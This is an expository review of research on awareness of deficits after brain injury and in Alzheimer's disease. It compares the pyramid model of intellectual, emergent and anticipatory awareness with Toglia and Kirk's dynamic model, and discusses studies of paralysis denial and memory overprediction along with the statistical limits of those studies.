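Moro and colleagues used a separate task to test emergent awareness in the same 12 patients. Each patient judged how well she could perform five two-handed actions: tying a knot, closing a coffee pot, clapping, cutting paper and dealing cards. The examiner asked before, during and after each attempt. A patient scored 3 if, as soon as the examiner told her to do the action, she realised she would have trouble, 2 if she realised while trying, 1 if she admitted a problem only after failing, and 0 if she maintained that she had done it correctly.

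The researchers concluded that three patients had emergent awareness. But they set the threshold at the upper quartile of the group's own scores, so about a quarter of the patients would pass it however aware they were. The individual scores are more informative. Across the 60 attempts, patients recognised a problem 5 times before starting, 14 times during the attempt and 24 times only afterwards, and in the other 17 they never recognised it. Every patient admitted a problem with at least one action.

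None of the three highest-scoring patients was among the five who had shifted their grip. Patients who did well on one task tended to do badly on the other (correlation −0.68). This evidence is weak because there were only 12 patients, but it counts against the idea that implicit awareness is a lesser form of the awareness that emerges during an attempt.

If a patient says that her arm is fine and then finds that she can't close the coffee pot, she has noticed a failure without first knowing about the deficit. She fits the pyramid only if "knowing" is defined very loosely. Moro and colleagues credit patients with a degree of intellectual awareness if, for example, they can say that they are in hospital for rehabilitation. But a patient couldn't predict from that alone that she will fail with a coffee pot. If intellectual awareness requires knowing about the paralysis itself, emergent awareness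 can occur without it.

A 78-year-old woman in the study denied most of her paralysis in the interview, but when the examiner told her to begin, she realised that she would fail at four of the five actions. Moro and colleagues count this as emergent awareness, but it was also a late form of anticipatory awareness because she had not yet tried the actions. Her online awareness was much better than the offline beliefs she had expressed in the interview.

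Trying to move helped these patients, although it had misled those who watched the rubber arm. Moro and colleagues suggest that it helped because these patients were confronted with their failure. Patients may also find it harder to overlook a coffee pot that stays open than an arm that stays still.

Patients often do not retain what they learn from such an attempt. In 1981, Willanger and colleagues reported on 55 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Eleven acknowledged their paralysis only when an examiner demonstrated it, and most of them soon stopped doing so. Another 14 still denied it after at least three demonstrations. Marcel and colleagues also found patients who noticed their failures and quickly forgot them.

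A patient may fail to learn from an attempt for reasons other than forgetting. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, asked 11 patients with anosognosia and 15 without it to predict, from 0 to 10, how well they could do a two-handed action such as putting on gloves. The patients tried it for up to a minute, rated the attempt, and immediately predicted how well they could do it now. They did this once with the objects on their right, and once with a different action and the objects on their left.

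Most of the patients with anosognosia recognised that they had failed, wherever the objects were. When the objects were on the right, most kept their new predictions close to their ratings of the failed attempt, but when the objects were on the left, most raised their predictions again, even though they had no break in which to forget the failure. The difference between the two sides was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it needs replication in a larger group.

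Kirsch and colleagues suspected that neglect made patients give too little weight to failures on the left. They modelled the new prediction as follows:

new prediction = old prediction + weight × (rating of the attempt − old prediction)

If a patient predicts 8 and then rates her attempt at 1, a weight of 1 gives a new prediction of 1, and a weight of one half gives 4.5. The researchers calculated the weight in two ways, from the severity of each patient's neglect and from her stated confidence in her ratings. The version based on neglect came closer to the patients' actual predictions for objects on the left.

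This result is compatible with the pyramid model, in which patients must be able to notice failures before they can predict them, but it shows that noticing is not enough. The patients had just reported a failure and still predicted that they would do better. A therapist who saw only the poor prediction might conclude that the patients could not recognise their failures, when most of them could.

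## 2000 to 2007: the hierarchy is disputed and tested

In *Understanding awareness deficits following brain injury*, Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a pyramid of three kinds of awareness is too simple, partly because the same patient may foresee a problem in one task and overlook it in another. A therapist therefore can't describe her just by the highest level she has reached. They replaced the levels with a distinction between what a person knows before a task and the awareness that the task activates.

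### Stored knowledge and the task at hand

In Macey Cho's summary of the model, stored knowledge covers a person's own abilities and limitations, and also how tasks and strategies work. It is therefore broader than the intellectual awareness described by Crosson and colleagues. For example, a patient may know that her memory is poor but still predict that she can cook a twelve-step recipe without the book, because she underestimates how much she will have to remember.

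When a patient begins a particular task, she judges how hard it will be, monitors her work, and evaluates the result. Sigala and colleagues match the judgement of difficulty to anticipatory awareness and the monitoring to emergent awareness. In Toglia and Kirk's model, both belong to online awareness, and neither is a higher level than the other.

Stored knowledge and online awareness influence each other. A patient's mood and her beliefs about herself affect what she expects from a task. While she works, she compares what happens with what she expected, and if she notices a difference she may slow down or try another strategy. Toglia and Goverover (2022), in *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness*, explain that repeated differences gradually change her stored beliefs too. These beliefs are fairly stable, whereas online awareness can change from one task to the next.

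Suppose a former cook has had trouble keeping track of two things at once since a head injury. He says so when his therapist asks. In the kitchen, he finishes the sauce before he starts the fish because he expects to burn one of them otherwise. When a phone call distracts him, he smells the pan and turns down the heat. The next day, the therapist gives him a bank statement and a month's bills and asks him to plan a budget. He expects to finish in ten minutes, switches back and forth between the papers, leaves out the rent, and hands her the budget without noticing the mistake.

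He showed anticipatory and emergent awareness in the kitchen but neither at the desk, although his general opinion of himself had not changed between the two tasks. He has cooked for decades and can compare today's work with thousands of earlier meals, but he may never have planned a budget before. The smell of a burning pan can also alert him to a mistake, whereas leaving the rent out of a budget gives no such obvious sign. He might still miss the burning pan if he were tired and the kitchen were noisy.

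Toglia and Goverover cite two later studies that fit this picture. Rotenberg-Shpigelman's group found that people with brain injuries had less anticipatory and emergent awareness in complex everyday activities than in basic self-care. Nagele's group found that the online awareness of people with traumatic brain injuries differed between memory and executive function (the planning and control of behaviour), while their general awareness was about the same for both.

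A defender of the pyramid could accept all this by applying the pyramid to one task at a time. The cook would be at the top for cooking and at the base for budgeting. His therapist could then let him plan his own meals and could ask someone else to handle the bills.

The two models differ more sharply on whether a patient can notice or foresee a problem that she does not know she has. Crosson and colleagues said that she cannot. Toglia and Kirk did not make stored knowledge a condition of online awareness, and Sigala and colleagues regard this as the critical difference between the models. Toglia and Goverover describe a person who admits in an interview that everyday activities are difficult but cannot use this knowledge while doing them, and they add that the reverse can also happen. The first case fits the pyramid, because that person has reached only the base, so only the reverse case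 counts against it.

The idea that people learn from discrepancies creates the same problem for the pyramid as sudden paralysis does. A woman who learns from repeated failures that her memory is poor must notice those failures before she believes she has a deficit. Crosson and colleagues could reply that she knows about the deficit "at some level" as soon as she notices a failure, but then a therapist could not use the pyramid to infer anything about what she will notice.

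### Dressing, planning meals and managing money

In *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury* (2001), Abreu, Seale and colleagues looked for the hierarchy in 55 people with brain injuries at a residential rehabilitation centre, using ten people without brain injuries as a comparison group. They assessed intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness for dressing, meal planning and money management, and compared participants' own judgements with clinicians' ratings of how well the participants did.

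The patients judged their abilities more favourably than the clinicians did, at all three levels and in all three tasks. The researchers found no statistical support for a hierarchy among the levels.

An important strength of the design was that it assessed all three kinds of awareness on the same tasks. A patient could not appear to have one kind and lack another merely because the researchers had asked about her memory in one test and her walking in the other. The tasks were also ones patients need to do in daily life, unlike repeating a list of words.

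However, failing to find support for a hierarchy is weaker than finding evidence that there is none. Abreu and colleagues limited their conclusion to the three kinds of awareness "as defined and measured" in their study and called for new definitions. When researchers score all three kinds by comparing a patient's judgement with a clinician's, a patient who habitually rates herself highly will do badly on each. Her scores may then look alike even if she foresees far fewer problems than she notices. The centre also admitted people who seemed able to return to independent living, so it may have had few patients with very poor awareness.

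Bivona, Ciurli and colleagues (2020), in *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale*, object more broadly to relying on what patients say. A patient who tells an examiner that she will have trouble with money may only be repeating what her family has told her. In their view, someone who sees her in daily life has to confirm that she acts on this knowledge, for example by avoiding things that have become dangerous for her. This is a demanding standard, because a patient might have anticipatory awareness of a problem and still do nothing to compensate for it.

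### Predicting words and finger taps

A numerical prediction avoids some of the problems with ratings because the examiner can check it against an objective score. Fischer, Trexler and Gauggel (2004), in *Awareness of activity limitations and prediction of performance*, compared such predictions with a questionnaire. They tested 24 patients with brain injuries, caused by accidents or by disorders of the brain's blood vessels, and 22 patients with orthopaedic disorders. The orthopaedic patients were a useful comparison group because they also had physical limitations and were undergoing treatment, but had no brain injury that might impair their awareness.

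Patients predicted how many words they would learn from a list and how many times they would tap a finger. They also rated their everyday abilities on the Patient Competency Rating Scale, a 30-item questionnaire, and staff rated the patients on the same items.

The patients with traumatic brain injuries overpredicted their memory performance, but neither they nor the orthopaedic patients overpredicted their tapping. The questionnaire results were similar. Both groups agreed with the staff about their physical abilities and basic self-care. On the social and emotional items, and on the scale as a whole, the patients with brain injuries rated themselves higher than the staff did, while the orthopaedic patients rated themselves lower.

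Many of the patients may have been able to tap at a normal speed, which would weaken these results as evidence for Toglia and Kirk's proposal that awareness differs between kinds of task. A patient with no deficit in tapping can predict her score correctly by assuming that nothing has changed since her injury, so her accuracy doesn't show whether she can recognise a deficit. Comparing awareness of memory with awareness of movement requires patients with deficits in both.

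The questionnaire and the predictions agreed poorly for individual patients, although the average results looked similar. If half the patients in a group overrate themselves on the questionnaire and the other half overpredict their recall, the group will overestimate itself on both measures on average, but a therapist cannot assume that a patient who overestimates herself on one also does so on the other.

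Fischer and colleagues suggested that the two measures might capture different aspects or levels of awareness. But the measures also covered different abilities. On the questionnaire, patients most clearly overestimated their social and emotional abilities, whereas the prediction was about remembering a list of words. A patient could be realistic about her memory but unrealistic about how well she gets on with people, and her two results would then disagree even if both tests measured the same level of awareness.

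### All three kinds in the same patients

In *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2006) used a different method for each kind of awareness. They tested 31 patients with traumatic brain injuries and 31 healthy people. They measured stored knowledge with an interview and three questionnaires, and scored the questionnaires by the difference between participants' ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them.

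To measure emergent awareness, the researchers had participants monitor their own errors during tasks that required sustained attention. In a typical task, digits appear one at a time, and the participant presses a button for every digit except 3. People easily fall into a rhythm and press for the 3 as well. The mistake is obvious to anyone paying attention, so an examiner can count how many errors a participant notices.

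For anticipatory awareness, participants predicted their performance on two cognitive tasks.

Emergent and anticipatory awareness were strongly related: people who noticed more of their errors also tended to make better predictions. Stored knowledge, measured by the interview and questionnaires, did not correlate with either.

The strong relationship is surprising because noticing a lapse of attention does not seem to require the same knowledge as predicting a test score. The correlations fit well with Toglia and Kirk's account, which treated noticing and foreseeing as parts of one process, distinct from stored knowledge.

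Noticing errors and predicting performance could also be correlated because both depend on attention. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that sustained attention was related to both. A patient whose mind wanders may miss her errors and give little thought to her predictions. If so, better attention might improve both abilities even if neither is necessary for the other.

The choice of participants also affects the correlation. If patients notice fewer errors than healthy people and also predict less accurately, combining the two groups will produce a positive correlation even if the two abilities are unrelated among the patients. Only a correlation within the patient group can show that patients who notice more errors also predict better.

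The lack of a correlation between stored knowledge and online awareness is uncertain, because a study of this size could easily miss a moderate relationship. Even if 31 patients showed a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.35. With 62 participants, it would still run from about −0.25 to 0.25.

Toglia and Kirk also suggested that the severity of cognitive deficits might affect how well people foresee, notice and correct errors, but not how well they know their deficits. The link between attention and both kinds of online awareness gives some support to the idea about errors. In support of the idea about knowledge, O'Keeffe and colleagues found that patients with low and high self-awareness did not differ in injury severity or on standard cognitive tests. The patients with low awareness were more likely to be disinhibited and to have problems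 with other people. The result on injury severity may not be typical, though. Sigala and colleagues cite a systematic review by Dromer and colleagues in which eight of ten studies linked more severe injuries to poorer awareness.

### A prerequisite can produce a weak correlation

If intellectual awareness is a prerequisite for emergent awareness, as the pyramid holds, nobody will have emergent awareness without it, but many people may have intellectual awareness and nothing more. The two therefore need not be strongly correlated, and a correlation near zero would not refute the pyramid.

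Suppose that an examiner could establish without error whether each of 40 patients knows about her memory problem and whether she notices when it makes her fail:

| | Notices failures | Does not notice failures |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the deficit | 4 | 32 |
| Does not know about the deficit | 0 | 4 |

None of these patients notices failures without knowing about the deficit, so they fit the pyramid. But the correlation between knowing and noticing is only 0.11. Most patients who know about the deficit do not notice its effects, so finding out that a patient knows about it does little to help the examiner predict what she will notice.

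Now suppose that another 40 patients give these results:

| | Notices failures | Does not notice failures |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the deficit | 17 | 3 |
| Does not know about the deficit | 3 | 17 |

The correlation is high, at 0.70, but three patients notice failures without knowing about the deficit, which would be impossible if the pyramid were correct. A researcher who looked only at the correlations would think that the second group supported the pyramid and the first did not.

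When knowing is a strict prerequisite for noticing, the correlation depends entirely on how common each of them is. If q is the proportion of patients who know about the deficit and p is the proportion who notice failures, then

correlation = √[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

In the first group, p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, which gives a correlation of 0.11. The correlation reaches 1 only if as many patients notice their failures as know about their deficit. It approaches zero when almost everyone knows or almost nobody notices. It can't be negative if the pyramid is right, so a clearly negative correlation would count against the pyramid, but a small positive one would not.

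A perfect hierarchy can produce the kind of pattern that O'Keeffe and colleagues found. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 93 know about their deficit, 30 of those 93 also notice failures, and 18 of those 30 also foresee them. Noticing and foreseeing then have a correlation of 0.72, while knowing has a correlation of only 0.18 with noticing and 0.13 with foreseeing. A study with 31 patients, or even with 62 participants, would usually fail to detect the two smaller correlations.

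This example shows that the correlations in the study cannot rule out the pyramid, but not that the patients fitted it. The example works only if nearly everyone knows about the deficit. It also sorts people into those with and without each kind of awareness, whereas the researchers used graded scores. The low agreement between questionnaire and predictions in the study by Fischer and colleagues cannot rule out the pyramid either.

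These studies are better evidence against another idea, that awareness is a single ability that any one test can measure. A patient's answers in an interview did not show how well she would predict a score or notice an error. Whether or not the pyramid is right, a therapist who has established that a patient knows about her memory problem still has to find out whether she can use that knowledge.

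### Looking for the missing patients

A researcher could test the pyramid directly by looking for patients who have a higher kind of awareness but lack a lower one. On a graph of graded scores, with stored knowledge on the horizontal axis and emergent awareness on the vertical axis, the upper left corner should be empty if the pyramid is correct, because nobody with little stored knowledge should notice many failures. The other three corners can contain any number of people.

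A few patients who seem to notice their failures without knowing about their deficit would not be enough to refute the pyramid, because tests can misclassify patients. Suppose an interview wrongly classifies one in ten patients who know about their deficit as unaware of it. Among 20 patients who both know about their deficit and notice their failures, two will then seem to notice without knowing. The researcher would need to find more such patients than these errors could explain, or to test the same patients again and get the same result.

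The result also depends on how much evidence the researcher requires for each kind of awareness. If a patient must describe her deficit in detail to count as knowing about it, but needs to notice only one error to count as having emergent awareness, many patients will seem to violate the pyramid. If the standard for knowing is lenient and the standard for noticing is strict, perhaps none will. The researcher should therefore choose the standards before looking at the results, and check whether other reasonable choices would change the conclusion.

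A detailed study of one patient can be more informative than a correlation across many. In the study by Moro and colleagues, the woman who denied most of her paralysis foresaw most of her failures once the examiner told her to begin. She seems to be a case that the hierarchy rules out. Her interview and her attempts concerned the same paralysed arm. However, she did not deny the paralysis completely, so her awareness in the interview may not have been low enough to count as absent.

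### Studies since 2015

Most recent studies still compare averages and correlations. Toglia and Goverover found 13 studies that measured both general and online awareness. Only three covered awareness before, during and after a task. Six measured general awareness and anticipation, and six measured general awareness and error monitoring during a task.

Studies disagree about whether general and online awareness are correlated. Researchers found no clear relationship between them in people with bipolar disorder, Huntington's disease or aphasia, a language disorder. But in 2015, Dockree's group found that patients with traumatic brain injuries who overestimated their everyday abilities also noticed fewer errors in laboratory tasks. An earlier study by O'Keeffe and colleagues, including Dockree, had found no such relationship. One kind of awareness could be a prerequisite for another whether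 the correlation between them is weak or strong, so these disagreements do not help to decide whether the pyramid is right.

Comparing diagnoses comes closer to testing the pyramid. According to Toglia and Goverover, people with dementia, traumatic brain injury, stroke or Huntington's disease seem to have more trouble with online awareness than with general awareness. This is consistent with the pyramid, since people can know about a deficit and still miss its effects. People with multiple sclerosis or bipolar disorder seem to have more trouble with general awareness, which is harder to reconcile with the pyramid.

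Even the opposite pattern is not decisive, because a group average can hide what happens in individual patients. A patient's general awareness may also look poor because she reports more problems than a relative does, but that does not necessarily mean she is unaware of a deficit. Depression could make her too pessimistic, or she might know about difficulties the relative has never seen.

The tests often differ in subject as well. Toglia and Goverover found only two studies that measured general and online awareness in relation to the same activity. In one, students who knew more about their handwriting in general also judged it better during the task. In the other, by Chen and Toglia in 2019, patients with spatial neglect after a stroke seemed to have more trouble with online awareness than with general awareness, which is consistent with the pyramid.

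Researchers disagree about which test measures which level. To measure online awareness, some use an interview about how patients anticipate and notice difficulties. Toglia and Goverover say this interview measures general awareness, because the patient is not doing a task while answering. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* places questionnaires at the top of the pyramid, as a measure of anticipatory awareness, because patients who fill them in have to judge their deficits and also relate that knowledge to a period of time.

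O'Keeffe and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire to measure stored knowledge, which belongs at the base of the pyramid. How researchers classify the questionnaire can determine whether a result supports or contradicts the hierarchy. Suppose a patient answers the questionnaire accurately but misses her errors during a task. Her results fit the pyramid if the questionnaire measures intellectual awareness, but contradict it if the questionnaire measures anticipatory awareness, because she has reached the top level without the middle one.

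Bivona and colleagues' scale avoids this confusion by having therapists rate each kind of awareness separately, for physical, cognitive, emotional and other difficulties. The therapists observe the patient over up to ten sessions and ask physiotherapists and relatives what they have seen. They give a score of 0 if the patient recognises a difficulty spontaneously, 1 if she needs a cue, and 2 if she does not recognise it even with one.

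In a preliminary study of 25 patients with severe brain injuries, the scores for the three kinds of awareness were highly correlated. The three abilities may usually occur together, but the same therapist gave all three scores, and an overall impression of the patient may have influenced each one. The scores for emergent awareness were also the least reliable. Their correlation with an experienced neuropsychologist's independent judgement was only 0.33, compared with 0.67 for stored knowledge and 0.62 for anticipatory awareness.

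Bivona and colleagues did not test the order of the three kinds of awareness, but their scale would make it possible. Researchers could count the patients who spontaneously notice or foresee a particular difficulty but do not recognise it outside a task, even after a cue. A different person could rate each kind of awareness to prevent one impression from influencing every score.

Researchers would also need to follow the same patients over time. Only two of the 27 studies of general and online awareness that Toglia and Goverover reviewed did so. If people learn about their deficits by noticing failures, patients who notice their failures but don't yet know about their deficits should be most common soon after an injury and become rarer as their beliefs catch up. A study that tests each patient once, months or years later, could find no one in this state, which the hierarchy rules out, even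 though many of its patients had passed through it.

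## 2006 to 2026: Alzheimer's patients correct their estimates and then lose the correction

In 1986, Schacter's group found that patients with Alzheimer's disease overpredict their recall. Other researchers then tried to find out why, and how patients' estimates change after they see how badly they did. A patient may judge herself fairly accurately just after a test and overestimate her memory again an hour later.

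### Right about a relative, wrong about oneself

McGlynn and Kaszniak (1991), in *When metacognition fails*, asked patients with Alzheimer's disease to predict how they and a relative would score on several cognitive tasks. The relatives also predicted the patients' scores. On most tasks, the patients' predictions about themselves disagreed with both their actual scores and their relatives' predictions, but their predictions about their relatives were generally accurate. Trosset and Kaszniak set out to improve the scoring used in this study.

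A patient's prediction about a relative shows whether she has misjudged the task or herself. Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's disease predicts that she will recall 9 words from a list of 15, but she recalls 4 and her husband recalls 9. Her error about herself doesn't show why she was five words too high. If she predicted 14 for her husband, she was five too high for him as well, and she probably thinks the list is easier than it is. If she predicted 9 for him, she was right, so she knows roughly how hard the list is for a healthy person and misjudged only herself. Subtracting her error about him from her error about herself gives zero in the first case and five in the second.

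The control works less well if the patient expects everyone to perform normally, because she will then be right about a healthy husband without having thought about his memory in particular. A harder test would ask her about someone whose memory is as poor as hers. Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*, describe a study that came close to this. Patients read short descriptions of fictional people, recognised difficulties similar to their own, gave suitable advice, and could tell these people from others who had no difficulties. Some patients can therefore recognise memory loss in another person.

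When a patient predicts a relative's performance accurately but misjudges her own, either denial or an outdated self-image could explain the error, as with the patients whom Reisberg's group tested.

### Better predictions after seeing the words

In 2000, Moulin, Perfect and Jones asked patients to predict their recall before they saw a list and again after they had studied it. Silva, Pinho and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer*, report that the first predictions were off by an average of 1.9 to 4.4 words. The later predictions were much more accurate. In one experiment, the patients were off by 1.50 words and healthy older people by 1.68.

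The patients changed their predictions before they had failed to recall anything, so the improvement must have come from seeing the words. Healthy participants recalled more of the same list, so the patients had to predict lower numbers to be equally accurate. This suggests that they took some account of their own poor memory, rather than learning only that the list was hard.

Silva and colleagues add that patients and healthy people often make similar predictions before they see a list, as they did in the study by Souchay's group. If both groups are only guessing a number that seems reasonable for anyone, a patient's first prediction can be far too high even though she would judge herself sensibly if she had some information to base her judgment on.

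### From a failure to a changed belief

The Cognitive Awareness Model describes how a person who fails at something should come to know that her abilities have declined. Agnew and Morris proposed it in 1998 to explain why patients with Alzheimer's disease differ so much in their awareness. Morris and Mograbi revised it in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* (2013).

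Suppose a woman forgets that her son is coming to lunch, and he arrives to find that she has cooked nothing.

1. The event enters her short-term memory and then her long-term memory for events.
2. A comparator checks the event against her personal database, a store of general knowledge about herself. The database includes the belief that she has a good memory.
3. The event and the belief do not match. The comparator detects this, and she realises that something is wrong with her memory.
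4. Her brain updates the database, so that the next day she still believes her memory has become unreliable, even if she has forgotten the details of the lunch.

Unlike the comparator in the motor-prediction account of paralysis, this one checks an event against a belief about oneself.

The model yields three types of anosognosia, depending on which part fails:

| Type | What fails | Does she realise, just after a test, that she did badly? | Does she know it an hour later? | Might she react to the failure without knowing why? |
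|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | The comparator | No | No | No |
| Mnemonic | The updating of the database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Primary | The system that makes the information conscious | No | No | Yes |

A patient with primary anosognosia would be unaware of all her deficits. She might still become upset during memory tests or start avoiding them, because the comparator can influence her feelings and behaviour without making her aware of the problem. In the original model, a patient with executive anosognosia would show no such reaction.

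An accurate postdiction is not enough to identify mnemonic anosognosia, because a patient whose comparator has failed might also give one. She might remember that she recalled four words and say so, without seeing that four is a poor score for her. To find out whether she detected a mismatch, an examiner must also ask whether she did worse than she expected.

The model puts knowledge about other people in a separate store, which could explain why McGlynn and Kaszniak's patients were right about their relatives but wrong about themselves. A single store that had stopped updating years ago would also explain this, because its information would still be accurate for a healthy relative but out of date for the patient.

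### Asking again after twenty minutes and after an hour

In *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, Ansell and Bucks (2006) tested the model with 18 people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease and 18 healthy older people. Participants predicted their recall before and after studying each of three ten-word lists. After recalling each list, they said whether they had done better or worse than expected. Twenty minutes after the third list, they predicted how many words they would recall from a fourth list, which they never received.

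Before the first list, the patients overpredicted by an average of 2.75 words, while the healthy participants tended to underpredict. The patients' judgements of whether they had done better or worse than expected correlated moderately with their actual errors (0.55, rank correlation). This is evidence against a failed comparator in most of them, because they could tell that they had fallen short of their predictions.

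The patients' predictions were lower before the third list than before the first (p = 0.03). After the 20-minute delay, their predictions had risen part of the way back. These later predictions did not differ significantly from those before the third list (p = 0.10), and their difference from the first predictions was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Ansell and Bucks concluded that the patients had largely kept the improvement.

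Silva and colleagues consider these results hard to interpret. With only 18 patients, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the patients had kept what they learned. If the borderline p-value had been slightly higher, by the same reasoning they would also have seemed to return to where they started. The patients also spent the delay with the examiner who tested them, which may have reminded them of the lists.

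Ansell and Bucks also asked six yes-or-no questions about everyday memory problems, which come closer to measuring intellectual awareness. The patients admitted to more problems after the three lists than before them. One of the questions was whether their memory was as good as ever. Just after the lists, the patients acknowledged a decline about as often as their relatives reported one, but 20 minutes later they acknowledged one no more often than at the start. Patients differed widely, and only nine of the 18 changed their total score by two points or more after the lists.

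Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*, gave 23 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy older people a test of memory for word pairs. Participants estimated their performance before the test, immediately after it, and again an hour later. The patients overestimated their performance before the test and were more accurate immediately after it, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as they had been at first.

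Mnemonic anosognosia should produce this pattern. Patients may lose most of the correction between 20 minutes and an hour, but the two studies used different tests and patients, so they cannot show how quickly it fades. To measure that, a researcher would need to ask the same patients to estimate their performance at several intervals.

Stewart and colleagues also compared patients' ratings of their own abilities with their carers' ratings of them. The gap was larger in patients with worse memories and was unrelated to their scores on other kinds of test. Part of the relationship with memory comes from how the gap is measured, which weakens the apparent support for the idea that poor memory causes unawareness. If every patient said her memory was fine, the gap would still be largest for those with the worst memories, because their carers would give them the lowest ratings.

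### Seven weeks later

Silva and colleagues asked whether patients could build a more accurate view of their memory over several weeks. They randomly assigned 51 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease to three kinds of memory training, each with eleven visits over six weeks. One group did memory exercises and received feedback on them. Another wore a camera that took pictures throughout the day, then later looked through them with the researcher. The third kept a diary.

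Before the training and about a week after it, the researchers read the patients a list of 12 words four times. The patients predicted their recall before each reading and tried to recall the words after it.

Before the first reading, the patients predicted they would recall 5.1 words on average, and after the training they predicted 5.9. Both predictions were much too high, since no group averaged more than 3.64 words on the first attempt at either visit. The patients who had received feedback did no better than the others. Once the patients had tried to recall the list, their predictions came within about one word of their scores.

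After the first attempt, patients with better recall also tended to predict higher scores than those with poorer recall. At the first visit, the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.04 on the first attempt and between 0.40 and 0.49 on the next three.

Patients' first predictions changed over seven weeks, so Silva and colleagues concluded that the patients must have stored something about their memory and had not simply forgotten how they performed. The researchers think patients form new beliefs about their memory but do not add what they learn during a test to the beliefs they use for a first prediction.

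The rise in the first predictions is not strong evidence that patients had stored information about their performance. The rise was about the same in all three groups, although recall improved only in the groups that did exercises or used the camera, and got worse in the diary group. Patients may have predicted higher scores because they assumed six weeks of training must have helped. They could have believed this without remembering how they had done.

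An examiner could ask a patient how she did on her last test before asking for a new prediction, to find out whether she has forgotten the result or remembers it but fails to use it. If she remembers recalling three words and still predicts six, forgetting cannot explain her error. Forgetting also could not explain the errors of some of the paralysed patients whom Kirsch and colleagues tested.

The study had no healthy comparison group, and healthy people's first predictions can be poor too. Silva and colleagues cite experiments by Connor's group in which the predictions healthy older people made before studying had the weakest relationship with their recall, and the correlation was negative. The correlation of 0.04 is therefore not a sign of anosognosia.

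Evidence from a longer period does suggest that patients and healthy people differ. Buckley's group followed 535 people without dementia and 152 people with it for about three years. People's ratings of how much they had changed matched their actual decline in the group without dementia, but in the group with dementia, people who performed worse rated themselves better.

### The petrified self

In 2009, Mograbi, Brown and Morris called the outdated self-image of patients with Alzheimer's disease the "petrified self". They proposed that patients keep an old, well-established idea of who they are, and that memory loss prevents them from updating it. This proposal develops Schacter's suggestion about his golfing companion.

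Patients' memories of their own lives are mostly consistent with this. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* reviews studies in which patients usually remembered the distant past better than recent years. They also remembered general facts about themselves, such as what work they did, for longer than particular events. A few studies found no advantage for older memories.

Schacter had also suggested that frontal damage makes it harder to suppress an old answer. Bastin and colleagues' study provides some support for this. Among the patients they followed who later developed Alzheimer's disease, those who were less aware of their everyday memory problems tended to have less grey matter in the left inferior prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggested that these patients might be less able to inhibit outdated knowledge about themselves.

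The metaphor means only that patients have trouble updating what they say about themselves, but it can make them sound less capable of change than they are. People with mild Alzheimer's disease can still tell a coherent story of their lives, and in one study they were more concerned than healthy people about how they had changed.

### Errors that an old self-image does not explain

Some patients misjudge their performance even just after a test, when they have had little time to forget how they did. An outdated self-image alone should not cause this. Correa's group asked 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease how many items they had just recalled on two memory tests. The patients overestimated, while healthy people and people with milder memory problems slightly underestimated. Clare's group had people with dementia rate their performance just after each part of a memory test. According to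 Brandt and colleagues, between half and two-thirds overestimated, compared with either their scores or their relatives' ratings, by an amount that was extremely rare among healthy people.

Many patients also have trouble judging individual answers. A woman who believes her memory is as good as it was ten years ago should be too confident in general, but she could still be more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. In 2016, Cosentino's group compared 22 patients who were aware of their memory loss with 27 who were not. The two groups were equally confident that they would recognise the answers they later got right, but the unaware patients were more confident than the aware ones about the answers they got wrong. An outdated self-image should raise confidence in both right and wrong answers.

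Poor memory can itself lower discrimination. To reduce this problem, Dodson's group gave patients in one condition extra exposure to the material, which raised their memory scores to the level of healthy people. The patients still judged individual answers poorly, but they could predict their overall scores.

Other patients have judged their own accuracy well on similar tests. Moulin's group asked 16 patients and 16 healthy people to pick out words they had seen before and rate their confidence in each choice. The patients recognised fewer words and were less confident, but they matched their confidence to their accuracy as well as the healthy people did. The studies may disagree because their tests or patients differed, but they are too small to settle this.

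A minority of patients underestimate themselves, which an outdated self-image from before their illness cannot easily explain. Latgé-Tovar and colleagues take this as a sign that some patients have a more general difficulty in judging their abilities. Depression might also explain some of the low estimates.

Memory loss can't be the whole explanation either. Cosentino, Metcalfe and colleagues (2007), in *Objective Metamemory Testing Captures Awareness of Deficit in Alzheimer's Disease*, point out that patients vary greatly in how aware they are of their memory loss, and nobody knows why. If failing to store new information were enough to cause unawareness, patients with similar memory loss should be about equally unaware.

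Brain scans are consistent with more than one cause of unawareness. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* describes studies that linked unawareness to frontal lobe damage, as expected in executive anosognosia, and others that linked it to weaker connections between frontal regions and the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. Weaker connections could prevent a patient from storing what she notices, or from using it when she judges herself.

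### Before dementia

Researchers have also studied whether this unawareness begins in people with mild cognitive impairment. In some studies participants underestimated their memory problems, in others they judged them correctly, and in a few they exaggerated them. Bastin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no reliable difference in awareness between people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy people.

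The conflict may arise partly because people with the same diagnosis have different outcomes. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third progress to Alzheimer's dementia, while 31% of people in another analysis returned to normal. Averaging their results together could hide poor awareness in those who are developing the disease.

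Bastin and colleagues' results support this explanation. On a questionnaire about everyday memory, the patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease were less aware of their problems than the other patients, who did not differ from healthy people. The first group's predictions for recently studied words had been no better than chance, but they had no such difficulty with questions about general knowledge. They had therefore not lost the ability to judge their memory altogether, but it failed for newly learned material, which their illness had made hard to remember.

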